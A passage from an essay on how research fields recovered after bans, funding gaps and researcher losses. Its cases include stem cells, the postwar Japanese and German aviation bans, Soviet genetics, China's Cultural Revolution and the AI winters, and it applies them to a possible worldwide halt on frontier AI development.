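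On this measure, American stem cell output in 2002 and 2003 was 59 percent lower than predicted from the comparison. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the shortfall had therefore disappeared while the limits were still in force. Estimates for single years are imprecise, however, so the recovery may not have been complete by 2007.

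American researchers at the 25 leading universities and those with foreign co-authors did most to close the gap. Researchers at the leading universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001, but the policy had no detectable effect on it after that. Furman and colleagues concluded that well-connected scientists had found other money or partners in countries with looser rules. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its researchers needed a few years to set up because privately funded work had to be physically separate from federally funded work.

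California went further and set aside $3 billion over ten years. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* estimates that the state produced 20 percent more stem cell publications as a result. Little of this money had arrived when the national recovery began, so it cannot explain the early recovery.

The decline also started before the policy could have caused it. American output was already down by about half in 2001, even though the announcement came in August and papers take at least six months to appear. The new administration had put grant applications on hold while it reviewed the question, and scientists did not know what it would decide. AI companies could similarly start losing people while governments are still negotiating a halt.

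Because this method counts papers, it cannot show whether a particular researcher left, and it misses anyone who moved to an unrelated subject. Many of those who left probably moved to related work. Compared with work on animal and adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict, American research on human embryonic stem cells fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues think the gap was brief partly because laboratories could switch between the two kinds of research.

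Developers could get around a national pause in AI in similar ways, by moving abroad or working with foreign partners. A worldwide halt that covered private companies would close both routes that American stem cell researchers used.

### Japan's aircraft engineers

After Japan surrendered in 1945, the American-led occupation banned civil and military aviation and all aircraft research, development and manufacture (The Japan Times, *Up up and away*, 2007). The ban on an aircraft industry lasted until April 1952. By then, Japan had almost no ability left to build aircraft, according to King and Nowack's *The Impact of Government Policy on Technology Transfer* (2003). The ban was not the only cause, because American bombing had already wrecked much of the industry.

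Japan's aircraft engineers mostly stayed in the country. Physics Today's *From planes to trains* (2015), a review of a book by the historian Takashi Nishiyama, notes that they could not or would not emigrate, while some Japanese physicists did. Many joined the young car industry, which owed much of its later success to them, according to The Japan Times' *Carmakers owe success to warplanes* (2005). Hideo Itokawa, who had designed a successful army fighter, turned to medical instruments and acoustics, including work on violins. *The End of the War and the San Francisco Peace Accord*, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, quotes him as saying that he felt his "very existence had become zero". He later led the group from which Japan's space research institute grew.

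Another group went to the railways. *From the old military technology in Japan to the railway technology* (Koyama, 2002) reports that the national railway hired 124 people in 1945 who had graduated in earlier years, 82 of them from the army, the navy or the state's aviation research institute. One was Tadashi Matsudaira, who had studied vibration in the Zero, the navy's main fighter. At the railway's research institute he worked out how the side-to-side snaking of a fast train's wheels could derail it. Another naval engineer, Tadanao Miki, argued that fast trains needed aerodynamic testing, and wind tunnel experiments began in 1953. This work led to the Shinkansen, the bullet train, which opened in 1964. Nishiyama, in *Cross-Disciplinary Technology Transfer in Trans-World War II Japan*, considers this movement of engineers the pivotal part of the story.

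Japan's aircraft engineers evidently kept their theoretical skills by using them on related problems at the railway. This helped Japan's trains more than its aircraft, since a designer with a satisfying railway job had little reason to return to aircraft work in 1952. AI researchers who spent a long halt working in drug discovery or robotics might also keep much of their skill but not return to AI.

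Japan restarted its aircraft industry by repairing American planes. In 1955 the government chose Mitsubishi to build the American F-86 fighter under licence, and the first one assembled in Japan appeared the next year. Mitsubishi staff spent several months at the original manufacturer's plant in Los Angeles and reproduced its tool rooms in Japan, down to the colour of the paint. At first, the company's designers spent 70 percent of their time translating drawings and converting measurements. The first 70 aircraft were essentially American kits.

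The learning was visible on the next fighter, the F-104. King and Nowack report that Mitsubishi's first F-104 took 25 percent fewer working hours than Lockheed's first. Lockheed was building an entirely new aircraft, whereas Mitsubishi had Lockheed's drawings and experience to work from, so the difference shows how much a good teacher helps.

Design took longer to recover. Several famous wartime designers, including Itokawa, helped design the YS-11 airliner, which first flew in 1962, ten years after the ban ended. It lost money. The F-1, Japan's first fighter of its own since the war, was developed from a training aircraft that first flew in 1971. The fighter entered production in 1977, but its operators restricted it to daylight for safety reasons, and only 80 were built. The delay was partly deliberate, because licences were cheap and the government wanted to learn step by step.

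Wartime experience may have sped up Japanese aircraft development after the ban, even though it took about twenty years to produce a supersonic aircraft. Japanese companies had taken roughly as long after the First World War to go from learning from European tutors to producing the Zero, and jets are much harder to design than propeller aircraft.

### Germany's idle decade

The four powers occupying Germany restricted research more broadly. The Control Council's *Law No. 25 Control of Scientific Research* (1946) banned applied research on military subjects and on a list of others, including aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rockets, ships and applied nuclear physics. Research on a second list of subjects required written permission. Basic research was mostly legal unless it needed large installations with military uses. Laboratories had to be licensed and submit regular reports, and the maximum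 penalty for violating the law was death.

The Allies also dismantled or blew up the wind tunnels, which would have stopped most experiments even without a law. The German Aerospace Center's *Floating peas and a patented clothes hanger* describes what the aerodynamicists did next. Some designed a process for sorting peas in a current of air. Others, who had studied how ice forms on wings, improved the refrigeration at a slaughterhouse in Göttingen. Albert Betz, the former head of the city's aerodynamics institute, patented a clothes hanger in 1949. Selected scientists wrote up their wartime research for the British, so the explicit knowledge survived, partly in foreign hands.

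Many German aeronautical researchers went abroad, some by choice and some because the Soviet Union took them by force. In May 1955, West Germany regained its sovereignty and with it the right to build aircraft. Von Gersdorff (2004), in *Transfer of German Aeronautical Knowledge After 1945*, found that many of the researchers returned after 1955 and used what they had learned abroad.

*The German Industry*, a 1961 survey in the British trade magazine *Flight*, describes the restart of German aircraft manufacturing well. Heinkel, Messerschmitt and Dornier had survived by making scooters, sewing machines and other goods, partly to keep skilled workers together. In the mid-1950s Heinkel began rehiring its old designers, and BMW reassembled its jet engine teams, according to *Time*'s *German Plane Builders*. Messerschmitt's only remaining machine from before 1945 was a drop hammer.

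By October 1961 German factories were finishing their first F-104 fighters, on schedule and, in Flight's judgement, well made. But the companies in southern Germany each had too few designers to take on a major project alone, so they had to pool their staff in Munich. Dornier was ahead of the others because its designers had developed a light aircraft in Spain during the ban, and the company had built more than 500 of them. The industry had 52,000 employees in 1970, compared with 100,000 in France and 240,000 in Britain, according to *The German Aerospace Industry* (1970). West Germany had less military ambition than either country, so a shortage of skills was only one possible reason for the difference.

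Nuclear energy recovered faster after a ban of about the same length. The occupation authorities had forbidden research on fission, the splitting of atoms, but other nuclear physics continued under a commission led by Werner Heisenberg, who pressed for reactor work to begin as soon as the ban ended. West Germany's first reactor, a research reactor near Munich, started on 31 October 1957, according to MLZ's *The “Atomic Egg” celebrates its 60th birthday* (2017). The reactor came from the United States. The first nuclear power for civilian use followed in 1961, according to DW's *Germany's love-hate relationship with nuclear* (2022). The American Institute of Physics' *Reviving German Science* describes the country as a leading exporter of nuclear technology within a decade of 1955, although the ban on building reactors formally ended only in 1960, according to *Fifty years of German nuclear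 legislation*.

The difference probably arose because German physicists had not lost much. They had not got a reactor working during the war, and in 1955 civilian nuclear power was new everywhere. Aircraft designers, however, had to catch up with rivals who had spent ten years moving from early jets to supersonic ones.

An earlier ban on German aviation did much less harm. The Treaty of Versailles restricted aviation after the First World War, but the Göttingen institute stayed open. DLR's *Aerodynamic research under the restrictions of the Treaty of Versailles* describes how the institute tested cars and trains in its wind tunnel, including a streamlined car by the former aircraft designer Edmund Rumpler in 1921. Kamp (2026), in *Military and civil aviation research at the Aerodynamics Research Institute in Göttingen*, found that it also continued militarily relevant work indirectly. When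 Germany rearmed in the 1930s, its aerodynamicists were in practice and had equipment. This suggests that keeping institutes open on neighbouring problems can make a halt easier to reverse, but also harder to maintain.

### Soviet genetics

In the 1920s and early 1930s the Soviet Union was a leading country in genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the existence of genes, gained political favour by promising better harvests. In August 1948 he told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party had approved his views. Officials then closed genetics laboratories, withdrew textbooks and stopped universities from teaching the subject. About 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or were demoted, according to a commonly cited figure. Lysenko kept his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964.

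Much of the worst damage came before the ban. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most famous plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. Other geneticists had been shot in the 1930s. A ban on research would not cause such losses by itself. Scientists who have seen colleagues arrested may also avoid a subject long after it becomes legal.

The geneticist Nikolai Dubinin spent several years studying birds for a forestry institute. Physicists, whom the government needed for nuclear weapons, later took in other geneticists under headings such as radiation biology. In 1957 a new institute in Siberia began genetics research under Dubinin, but Khrushchev had him removed as director two years later. His successor, Dmitry Belyaev, oversaw a well-known experiment in breeding tame foxes, which he could present as research on animal physiology.

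The field therefore had a core of experienced people when the ban ended, and could learn from foreign journals. But very few people had studied modern genetics as students in the previous sixteen years, when researchers abroad had discovered the structure of DNA and worked out the genetic code. Soviet universities had to retrain their biology teachers before they could train many geneticists. In 1974, ten years after Lysenko's protector lost power, the government still considered the country so far behind that it ordered a special programme in molecular biology.

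The survivors' skills mattered less than one might expect, because much of what they knew was out of date. The greater loss was the people who had never entered the field, and advances abroad made that loss more damaging.

### China's missing students

China's Cultural Revolution stopped the training of scientists in nearly every subject. In 1966 the government cancelled the national university entrance examination, and universities stopped admitting students. Many researchers had to leave their institutes to do farm work. At the 1965 rate of about 164,000 new students a year, universities would have admitted roughly 650,000 people during the four years without admissions. From 1970 universities took some students again, but chose them largely on political recommendation, and many had little schooling. The examination returned in December 1977. Graduate training, which had also stopped in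 1966, resumed in 1978.

Violence again makes the effects of the closures harder to isolate. In 1968, for instance, a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in rocket materials. But leaders shielded some military projects, and China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. Experienced teams could evidently keep working for a few years without new graduates.

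The gap became more serious in the mid-1990s, when people who should have started university between 1966 and 1976 would have been in their late thirties and forties, the age at which scientists often lead research groups. By then many of those trained before 1966 were retiring. A halt in training can do the most damage about twenty years after it ends, when few people would think of it as the cause.

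China filled part of the gap by sending students abroad. Between 1979 and 1989 a programme set up by the Chinese-American physicist T. D. Lee placed more than 900 of them in American graduate schools. Many stayed there for years or for good, but they could learn from scientists whose research had never stopped. By 1983 China had awarded its first 18 doctorates at home.

### Why some fields recovered quickly

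| Field | Length of halt | What continued meanwhile | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Nearly all other molecular biology | Bacteria made human insulin by 1978 |
| American gain-of-function research | 3 years | Other work on the same viruses | Best-known projects approved from 2018 |
| American embryonic stem cell research | 7½ years of funding limits | Private, state and foreign research | Close to the expected level by 2007 |
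| Japanese aircraft | 7 years | Railways, cars; aircraft abroad | Licensed fighter in 1956, own fighter in 1977 |
| West German aircraft | 10 years | Other engineering; aircraft abroad | Licensed F-104 in 1961, few designers |
| West German nuclear fission | 10 years | Other nuclear physics; reactors abroad | First reactor in 1957, leading exporter by about 1965 |
| Soviet genetics | 16 years | Some work under other names; genetics abroad | Still behind in 1974 |
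| Chinese graduate training | 12 years | Protected military projects; training abroad | First doctorates by 1983, gap in the 1990s |

The length of a stoppage clearly matters, but it does not alone determine the harm. In Germany, two fields stopped for about ten years, and one had much less trouble than the other. The stem cell limits lasted about as long as the Japanese aircraft ban but did far less harm, because most researchers could keep working on closely related subjects.

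The best way to divide these cases may be by whether training continued. None of the biology restrictions stopped universities from teaching the subject. The Soviet and Chinese bans cut off the supply of new researchers for more than a decade, and the effects lasted many years after the bans ended. MIRI's draft treaty would limit teaching, so it resembles the Soviet ban more than the Asilomar pause, although it would leave most of computer science open. A five-year halt would interrupt one or two generations of doctoral students, while the decades MIRI has in mind would interrupt several.

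Every recovery in the table also had help from people who had not stopped, or had at least been free to continue. Mitsubishi could copy a factory in Los Angeles, Germany could buy a reactor, and Chinese students could join American laboratories. A worldwide AI halt would remove this help, and the people restarting the work would have to rely on former colleagues and old records.

But the foreign progress that provided teachers also left the stopped fields behind. Soviet geneticists had to learn the molecular biology of the 1950s and 1960s, and German aircraft designers had to learn supersonic flight. After a worldwide halt, AI researchers would have no such backlog, because nobody would have legally gone further. They would need to recover only what they had once known, which would be easier, but they would have to do it without teachers.

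## What happens to science when researchers leave or funding lapses

Economists have tried to separate the effects of losing researchers from those of the war and purges that came with many of the bans. To do this, they have compared laboratories that lost people or money with otherwise similar ones that did not. Their cases include Nazi Germany, the sudden deaths of leading biologists, late payments of American research grants and the collapse of Soviet science budgets.

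### Losing people and losing buildings

In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scholars from German universities. Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centres of mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some universities lost nobody. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some science departments and missed others.

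*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used the two events to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. (A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ.) Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the second to about the 48th.

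Departments that had lost scientists in the dismissals were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years later, whereas the effect of the bombing did not last. A university could rebuild a laboratory once it had the money, but by then most of the dismissed scientists had careers abroad. A weakened department may also have found it harder to attract strong recruits.

The four-to-one ratio probably does not apply to AI. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and even physics was cheap in the 1930s compared with frontier AI, which depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars. Some facilities also take decades to replace, as with the Rocky Flats pit plant.

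Waldinger also studied whether the professors who stayed did worse after their colleagues left. *Peer effects in science* covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938, and finds that losing colleagues in the same department had no measurable effect on a professor's output. A version of the paper that also looks at students reports that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever they worked, and that PhD students depended on the quality of the local faculty.

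This suggests that departments fell behind mainly because they had lost the dismissed scientists' work and could not find equally good successors. The people who remained seem to have worked about as well as before. At an AI company, departures might do more harm to the work of those who remain. Professors in the same department often work on unrelated problems, but the people who train a frontier model all work on one system, which makes them more like co-authors.

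### When a leading scientist dies

A sudden death removes one person but leaves the surrounding laboratories with their buildings, budgets and students. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, at an average age of 57. They traced 5,267 medical school faculty members who had published with one of these scientists, and matched nearly all of them with a similar researcher whose eminent co-author had not died.

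After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, counting papers in prominent journals more heavily. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the data show no recovery. The economists suggest that co-authors first worked through ideas the dead scientist had left them, and that many felt the loss only when they next had to apply for a grant. An AI laboratory that restarted after a halt might also do well on old ideas for a year or two before its staff noticed which missing researchers they needed.

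Few of the co-authors were working on a project with the scientist when he or she died. On average, the pair had last published together about nine years earlier. The decline was largest for co-authors who worked on the most similar topics and for co-authors of the most heavily cited scientists. The economists found no sign that the dead scientists' influence over grants explained the decline, and concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Better documentation would not have prevented this, since the dead scientists' papers were still available.

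Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the narrow subfields where 452 leading scientists had been active before they died, some after a long illness. Papers by the scientists' past collaborators in these subfields fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, relative to similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive.

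Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the rise in other people's output outweighed the fall in theirs. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, collaborators would publish about two fewer and other people nearly eight more. The economists directly estimated the overall increase at about 5 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The count leaves out the dead scientist's own papers, so it does not show that a subfield produces more without its leading figure.

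The growth came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their papers drew on more recent research, and the number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1 percent rose by more than a third. While the leading scientist was alive, outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge them.

The departure of leading AI researchers might make room for new approaches in the same way, but the conditions look less favourable. There is some evidence that fewer outsiders entered subfields that were close-knit or had settled on a narrow set of techniques. The economists also warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work. Frontier AI is more like particle physics than typical laboratory biology. A newcomer can test an idea on a small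 model, but needs the support of a rich organization to test it on a large one.

### A grant that arrives three months late

Funding gaps mostly affect junior staff, who could in principle come back, unlike the senior scientists in the studies above. The standard grant for running an American biomedical laboratory, the National Institutes of Health's R01, lasts four or five years before the head of the laboratory has to apply for a renewal. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) covers only grants that the agency renewed. About a fifth of the laboratories in the sample got their money more than 30 days late, and the median delay in that group was 88 days.

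The researchers used payment records from 33 universities to find out who worked in each laboratory, and tax records to see where those people worked later. They compared laboratories whose funding arrived late with similar ones whose funding arrived on time.

In laboratories with only one R01, a late payment made people 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from American employment, an increase of about 40 percent. The difference lasted for at least five years. Some were still in the United States but had no recorded earnings. Others were missing from the 2020 census and had probably moved abroad.

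| Staff of laboratories with one R01 | Extra chance of leaving US employment | Share of these who left the country |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 percentage points | About half |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 6.1 percentage points | 70 percent |
| Faculty | No detectable effect | Not applicable |
| Born in the United States | 3.5 percentage points | 30 percent |
| Born abroad | About half the figure for the US-born | Nearly all |

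Late payments had no effect on any of these outcomes in laboratories with more than one R01, because the head could move salaries to another grant. Most other explanations for the departures would apply to both kinds of laboratory, so this difference makes it more likely that the missing money caused them. An AI company that could still sell access to its old models during a halt would also have another source of money for salaries, at least while customers kept paying.

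Few of the people who left American employment seem to have continued in research elsewhere. About 87 percent of the effect came from people who published less afterwards, rising to 96 percent among graduate students and postdocs. But publications are an incomplete measure, because a postdoc who joined a foreign drug company might use the same skills without publishing. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had continued, so they do not seem to have left for better offers.

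Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that uncertainty caused part of the harm. Only about a fifth of renewal applications succeed, so staff waiting for a decision had good reason to look for other work. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician had started a new job by the time the money came. Another had a union contract that required the laboratory to give staff six months' warning if their funding was not secure. People could therefore leave a laboratory whose money then arrived on time, and the study would not attribute their departures to a delay. A government planning an AI halt could avoid some early departures by telling staff in advance whether they would still be paid.

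In absolute terms, a late payment led only about three more of every 100 people in laboratories with one R01 to leave American employment. A five-year halt would last about twenty times as long as the median delay, but it would be wrong to multiply the effect by twenty, partly because longer delays did not do more damage within the range studied.

Starting in 2025, the Trump administration cancelled thousands of research grants, although courts restored some of them, and many others arrived late. A cancelled grant gives staff less reason to wait than a delayed one. Universities that lost many grants at once would also find it harder to move staff from one grant to another. Measuring departures the way Tham's team did takes years. Their employment records ended in 2018, and they needed the 2020 census to tell who had left the country. Surveys that ask scientists whether they plan to leave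 are much quicker, but many people who consider moving never do.

### A year's salary for $500

Soviet scientists faced a much larger loss of funding. The Soviet Union had roughly as many scientists as the United States. When it broke up in 1991, public money for research almost disappeared. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) describes laboratories without supplies or reliable water, and scientists who earned as little as $7 a month or went unpaid.

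By 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 35 percent in Russian universities and colleges and by 31 percent in industrial research. The Academy of Sciences, which had the most prestigious posts and did most of the country's basic research, had lost only 6.5 percent. These headcounts may understate the loss of working scientists, because a researcher could keep an unpaid post while earning a living elsewhere.

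According to Dezhina and Graham (2002), many leading scientists took top positions abroad, while thousands of others left science. Ganguli (2014) traced emigrants through the addresses on their papers. The flow to the United States jumped in the early 1990s and continued for several years, so some people waited a while before leaving.

In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran found little evidence that the arrival of Soviet scientists made scientists already in the United States more productive, although it was the country's largest sudden influx of scientists and ideas since the Second World War. The country did gain the immigrants' own work. If only some countries halted AI development, the others could gain the researchers who moved there, but they should not count on their existing researchers becoming more productive.

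In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million over two years to support former Soviet scientists. The first grants were $500 each, about a year's salary. To get the money out within four months, his foundation kept the criteria simple. Scientists qualified if they had published three papers since 1988 in journals on an approved list and said they intended to spend most of 1993 on research.

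Ganguli used this rule to estimate what the money achieved. A scientist who just reached three papers was probably much like one who just missed, except that only the first could get a grant. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), reports more than 28,000 recipients. At $500 each, the grants would have cost about $14 million. Among scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled the number of papers published and kept significantly more people in science, and these effects were long-lasting. Because the results apply to scientists near the three-paper minimum, they are weak evidence about whether $500 could have kept a world-famous physicist in Russia.

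According to the 2011 version, the grants kept people from leaving science, but mainly outside Moscow, where wages were lower and there were fewer other jobs. In Moscow, where moving abroad was easier, they seem to have reduced emigration.

Soros's foundation also gave the highest-rated applicants an extra $1,000 to share among their research teams. The leaders of these teams then published more, but also seem to have become more likely to emigrate. Ganguli's explanation is that the money kept them productive and therefore attractive to foreign employers. Paying AI researchers to stay in practice during a halt would carry the same risk if employers abroad were still hiring.

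Retaining researchers would cost far more in AI. The foundation could pay for a year of a scientist's time with $500 only because salaries had collapsed. Assuming average pay of $500,000, paying the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies for a year would cost $2.5 billion, which a large government could afford.

A survey of Russian scientists in 2002 and 2003, cited by Ganguli, suggested that Western aid programmes made them less likely to work for hostile states or terrorists. The centre that MIRI's drafters take as a model was one of these programmes, but discouraging such work is a different aim from keeping a team ready to restart.

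### Who leaves first, and who comes back

Junior people seem to leave first when money runs short, mainly because their jobs are temporary. Faculty in the American study had long contracts and university support, so a late grant did not push them out. Most AI companies have nothing like tenure, so a pause could put senior and junior staff at risk at the same time.

Outside job offers also affect whether researchers stay, although the evidence is less direct. The Soros grants did less to keep people in science in Moscow, where better-paid alternatives were available. Frontier AI researchers are among the best-paid engineers in the world, and software companies, banks and drug developers could all use their skills. Those with the most valuable general skills might therefore leave before those who know only how to run one company's training system. Their departure would harm research more than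 it would harm efforts to repeat an old training run.

Researchers also follow colleagues who leave. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that academics dismissed by the Nazis were more likely to emigrate if they had more ties to colleagues who had left in 1933 or 1934. The early emigrants helped others reach the places where they had settled. If the same happened during an AI halt, one respected researcher's move to a robotics company could lead to several more. Such a group would at least stay together, and a laboratory might later be able to rehire it as a team. The paper also found that these ties weakened over time, which is a reason not to wait too long before rehiring.

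Foreign staff are also at risk, because their right to stay in a country can depend on a job. A late grant drove abroad about one in 100 US-born staff and nearly two in 100 foreign-born staff, according to a rough estimate made by multiplying the table's figures for the American study. AI laboratories employ many people from abroad, and they could scatter quickly if a pause put their visas at risk.

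There is less evidence on how many people return. In the American study, any returns were too few to close the gap within five years, even though every laboratory regained its funding within months. By then someone else might have taken the old job, and the former postdoc might have settled in another country. Few of the scholars dismissed by the Nazis returned to German universities after 1945. German aircraft engineers did return in the mid-1950s, when the aircraft industry was restarting and needed their particular skills. Whether AI researchers came back would probably depend on how quickly laboratories could offer them their old kind of work.

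### The wider field carried on

In nearly all of these cases, other people in the same field kept working. The physicists Germany dismissed continued their research in Britain and the United States, and their former departments could read the results. Co-authors of biologists who died could find new collaborators, and a laboratory that lost a postdoc while waiting for a grant could hire another from a nearby university. Even in Russia, where funding for all of science collapsed, researchers could follow foreign journals or move abroad.

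The newcomers who revived subfields after a leading scientist's death had been active elsewhere, with current ideas and working laboratories. After a worldwide AI halt, few such people would be available.

In other ways, these studies may make a worldwide halt look worse than it would be, because part of the damage in each came from competition. A department that lost its best people fell behind because rivals kept hiring and publishing, and staff left unfunded laboratories partly because other employers wanted them. If every frontier laboratory stopped, none could hire researchers away from the others to train stronger models. Some researchers might prefer to stay at their company and maintain its existing models, especially if the pay was good and they expected the halt to end.

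Nobody could measure the balance between these effects by comparing laboratories, because a worldwide halt would leave none unaffected. The studies mostly count papers, but much of what frontier AI companies know never appears in one. The closest precedents for a decline across all of AI are the field's earlier slumps, which were much less complete than a halt.

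## What the AI winters did to researchers and skills

AI has had its own slumps, the AI winters, when money and interest dried up for years. Histories usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and a longer one that began in the late 1980s. Neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, partly fit the familiar account that researchers scattered and a later generation had to rebuild the knowledge they took with them. Figures for the field as a whole support that account much less.

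### A slump at a few laboratories

Accounts of the first AI winter usually start with a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, in which the mathematician James Lighthill opposed funding ambitious work on machine intelligence. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted grounds to withdraw funding from one controversial laboratory, in Edinburgh. Also in 1973, Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military use. Until then, ARPA had given large sums to a few favoured laboratories, mostly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition.

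Haigh looked for a wider decline and found growth. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, supposedly the worst point of the winter, it had 3,500. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

Joining a society is cheap, and some of these members worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them, so the figures don't measure how many experienced people left Edinburgh or MIT. But they make a widespread departure from AI very unlikely. Haigh suspects that the cuts get so much attention because people at the few laboratories that suffered most wrote the memoirs.

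### Counting the second winter

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules taken from human specialists. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports typical estimates of about $1 billion invested in 1985 alone. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that anyone with a few months' experience of AI could find a well-paid job. Then customers found the systems expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their narrow subjects. Ordinary workstations overtook the costly computers that several firms had built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. At the end of 1987, DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave up its flagship project to build a self-driving vehicle.

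This time, combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms*, also by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM. The decline took a few years to reach the main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Clancey and Mazzetti reported in *AAAI News* that its 1988 conference still had 5,588 paying participants, and AAAI (1990) put its membership at about 13,000. In 1993, AAAI's council heard that membership had been falling for two years and that income from exhibitors had "plummeted".

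Some of these losses were customers. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert-systems boom had made the conferences much larger and brought in substantial income. Only 43 percent of attendees at the 1988 meeting came from research, education or consulting, and many of the others worked for manufacturers, banks or the government. Attendance could therefore fall sharply without many researchers leaving the field.

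Haigh saw no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established faculty left for other subjects in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and postdocs. In American biomedical research, graduate students and postdocs were also the most likely to leave when grants arrived late. Haigh gives no figures for doctorates, grants or jobs, so it is hard to say how many young researchers AI lost. His history mainly covers the United States and Britain, whereas in South Korea AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

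### Neural networks before and after 1969

Totals can hide the loss of a particular skill, and neural networks are the best place to look for such a loss. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Researchers train it on examples instead of programming it with rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s.

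In the popular history, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT ended this work with their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with one adjustable layer have severe limits. The standard example is a network that should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be at least zero, or the network would fire with both inputs off. Each weight must exceed the threshold on its own, but their sum must not, which is impossible when the threshold is zero or higher. A second layer solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train two layers.

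The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). It shows that two of the leading American groups had given up by the mid-1960s, several years before *Perceptrons* was published. Both were stuck on the same problem, and Bernard Widrow, who led the group at Stanford, told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

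Widrow's group turned to adaptive filters, which remove interference from signals, and had much more success. His former colleague Marcian Hoff joined Intel and became known as the inventor of the microprocessor. The other group, at the Stanford Research Institute, hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them Lisp and built a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosenblatt carried on with perceptrons until he died in 1971, but by then he had lost most of his funding.

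So the pioneers left mainly because they had run out of ideas that worked. Minsky and Papert's book mattered more for what happened afterwards. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the rise of a rival school, which programmed computers with symbols and rules, turned the book into the official proof that the whole approach was hopeless. Minsky and Papert had proved much less. According to the pattern-recognition website 37 Steps, for almost 25 years anyone who presented work on networks with several layers could expect to be asked whether they had read Minsky and Papert. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, written while he was AAAI's president, admits that the young field had attacked and excluded neural networks along with other rivals.

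Work continued through the 1970s in places where that verdict mattered less. Olazaran names about a dozen researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States, many of whom had moved towards neuroscience or psychology. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the years after Lighthill's report. Lighthill had approved of using computers to study the brain, so research on neural networks could continue in Britain despite the cuts.

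These researchers were scattered, as is usually told. When some of them met in California in 1979, the organisers wanted to introduce people who, in James Anderson's words, "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it".

### What had to be rediscovered

The missing method for training several layers is called back-propagation. It measures the error in a network's output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, so that a program can adjust all the weights. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

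Control engineers had published mathematics closely related to backpropagation by 1969. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a version in the early 1970s and recalled showing it to Minsky, who told him it was not promising. In his 1974 thesis he applied it to forecasting instead, because few people wanted to hear about neural networks. Papert told Olazaran in the late 1980s that the 1986 experiments were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s.

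Neural network researchers had never had backpropagation, so they did not forget it. Werbos knew how to do it, but the people who needed it either did not meet him or did not believe him. The winter probably delayed them by about ten years by discouraging people from listening, rather than by destroying knowledge.

Widrow kept his skills by working on a related problem, as the Japanese aircraft engineers who went to the railways had done, but unlike most of them he returned to his original field. During his years away from neural networks, the training rule that he and Hoff had devised in 1959 was used in telephone equipment to cancel echoes and clean up signals in modems. In 1986 he went to a neural network conference in Utah, where nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his work from the early 1960s and he put up his hand. Within two years he was directing DARPA's study of neural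 networks.

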